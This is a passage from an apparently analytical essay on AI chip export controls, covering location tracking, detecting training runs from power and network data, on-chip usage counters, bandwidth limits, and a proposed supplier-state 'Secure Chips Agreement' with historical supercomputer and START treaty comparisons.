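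The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't confirm this. In mid-November the bill was one of three on chip security that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill.

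Control of mid-range supercomputers ended because makers sold thousands of them and lost track of the machines. Location checks would help with that problem for chips, but they would not reveal what a chip is doing, which inspectors couldn't establish for supercomputers either.

Monitoring what chips do is harder. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy, at least when nobody is trying to fool it. Even at that accuracy, most alarms could be false. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are AI training and the software is wrong 5 percent of the time in each direction, it will correctly flag 95 jobs and wrongly flag 495. Monitoring also gets harder as developers learn to divide training among many small sites.

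A counter built into each chip could record its operations directly. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop one, and that it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have it. Governments that started now might therefore not have this option until the early or middle 2030s. Scher and Thiergart suggest the simpler measure of limiting how fast data can enter or leave a small group of chips. The chips could still answer questions, since text takes up little space, but couldn't efficiently join a large training run elsewhere.

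### Agreement among supplier states

All these measures work better if the countries that supply chips and chip-making machines adopt the same rules. Heim suggested supplying chips only to countries willing to enforce those rules. Ansari describes a more ambitious proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

An agreement of this kind would address the failure of the satellite controls, which never bound France or Russia. Today's chip industry suits such an agreement better than the satellite industry did, because the leading chip suppliers are in a few countries that already cooperate with the United States. The agreement would not cover Chinese production, so it would become less effective as Huawei and its suppliers improved.

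Agreement among suppliers doesn't help if they all sell too much. The United States and Japan coordinated their supercomputer exports, but American companies still sold too many fast machines to track. A modern agreement would have to ban sales to unapproved buyers and also limit or track sales to approved ones.

Setting controls jointly with other suppliers could make thresholds harder to revise. In 1993 Japan stopped the United States from raising the supercomputer limit as far as it wanted. If every supplier had to approve each change to a compute threshold, reviews every couple of months would be of little use. The suppliers could avoid this by agreeing on a formula in advance or by letting a joint technical panel set the number.

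Inspections that include China would need agreement between rivals. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other inspect nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Those inspectors counted weapons, but AI inspectors would also need to know what the chips were computing, which a government may be much less willing to reveal.
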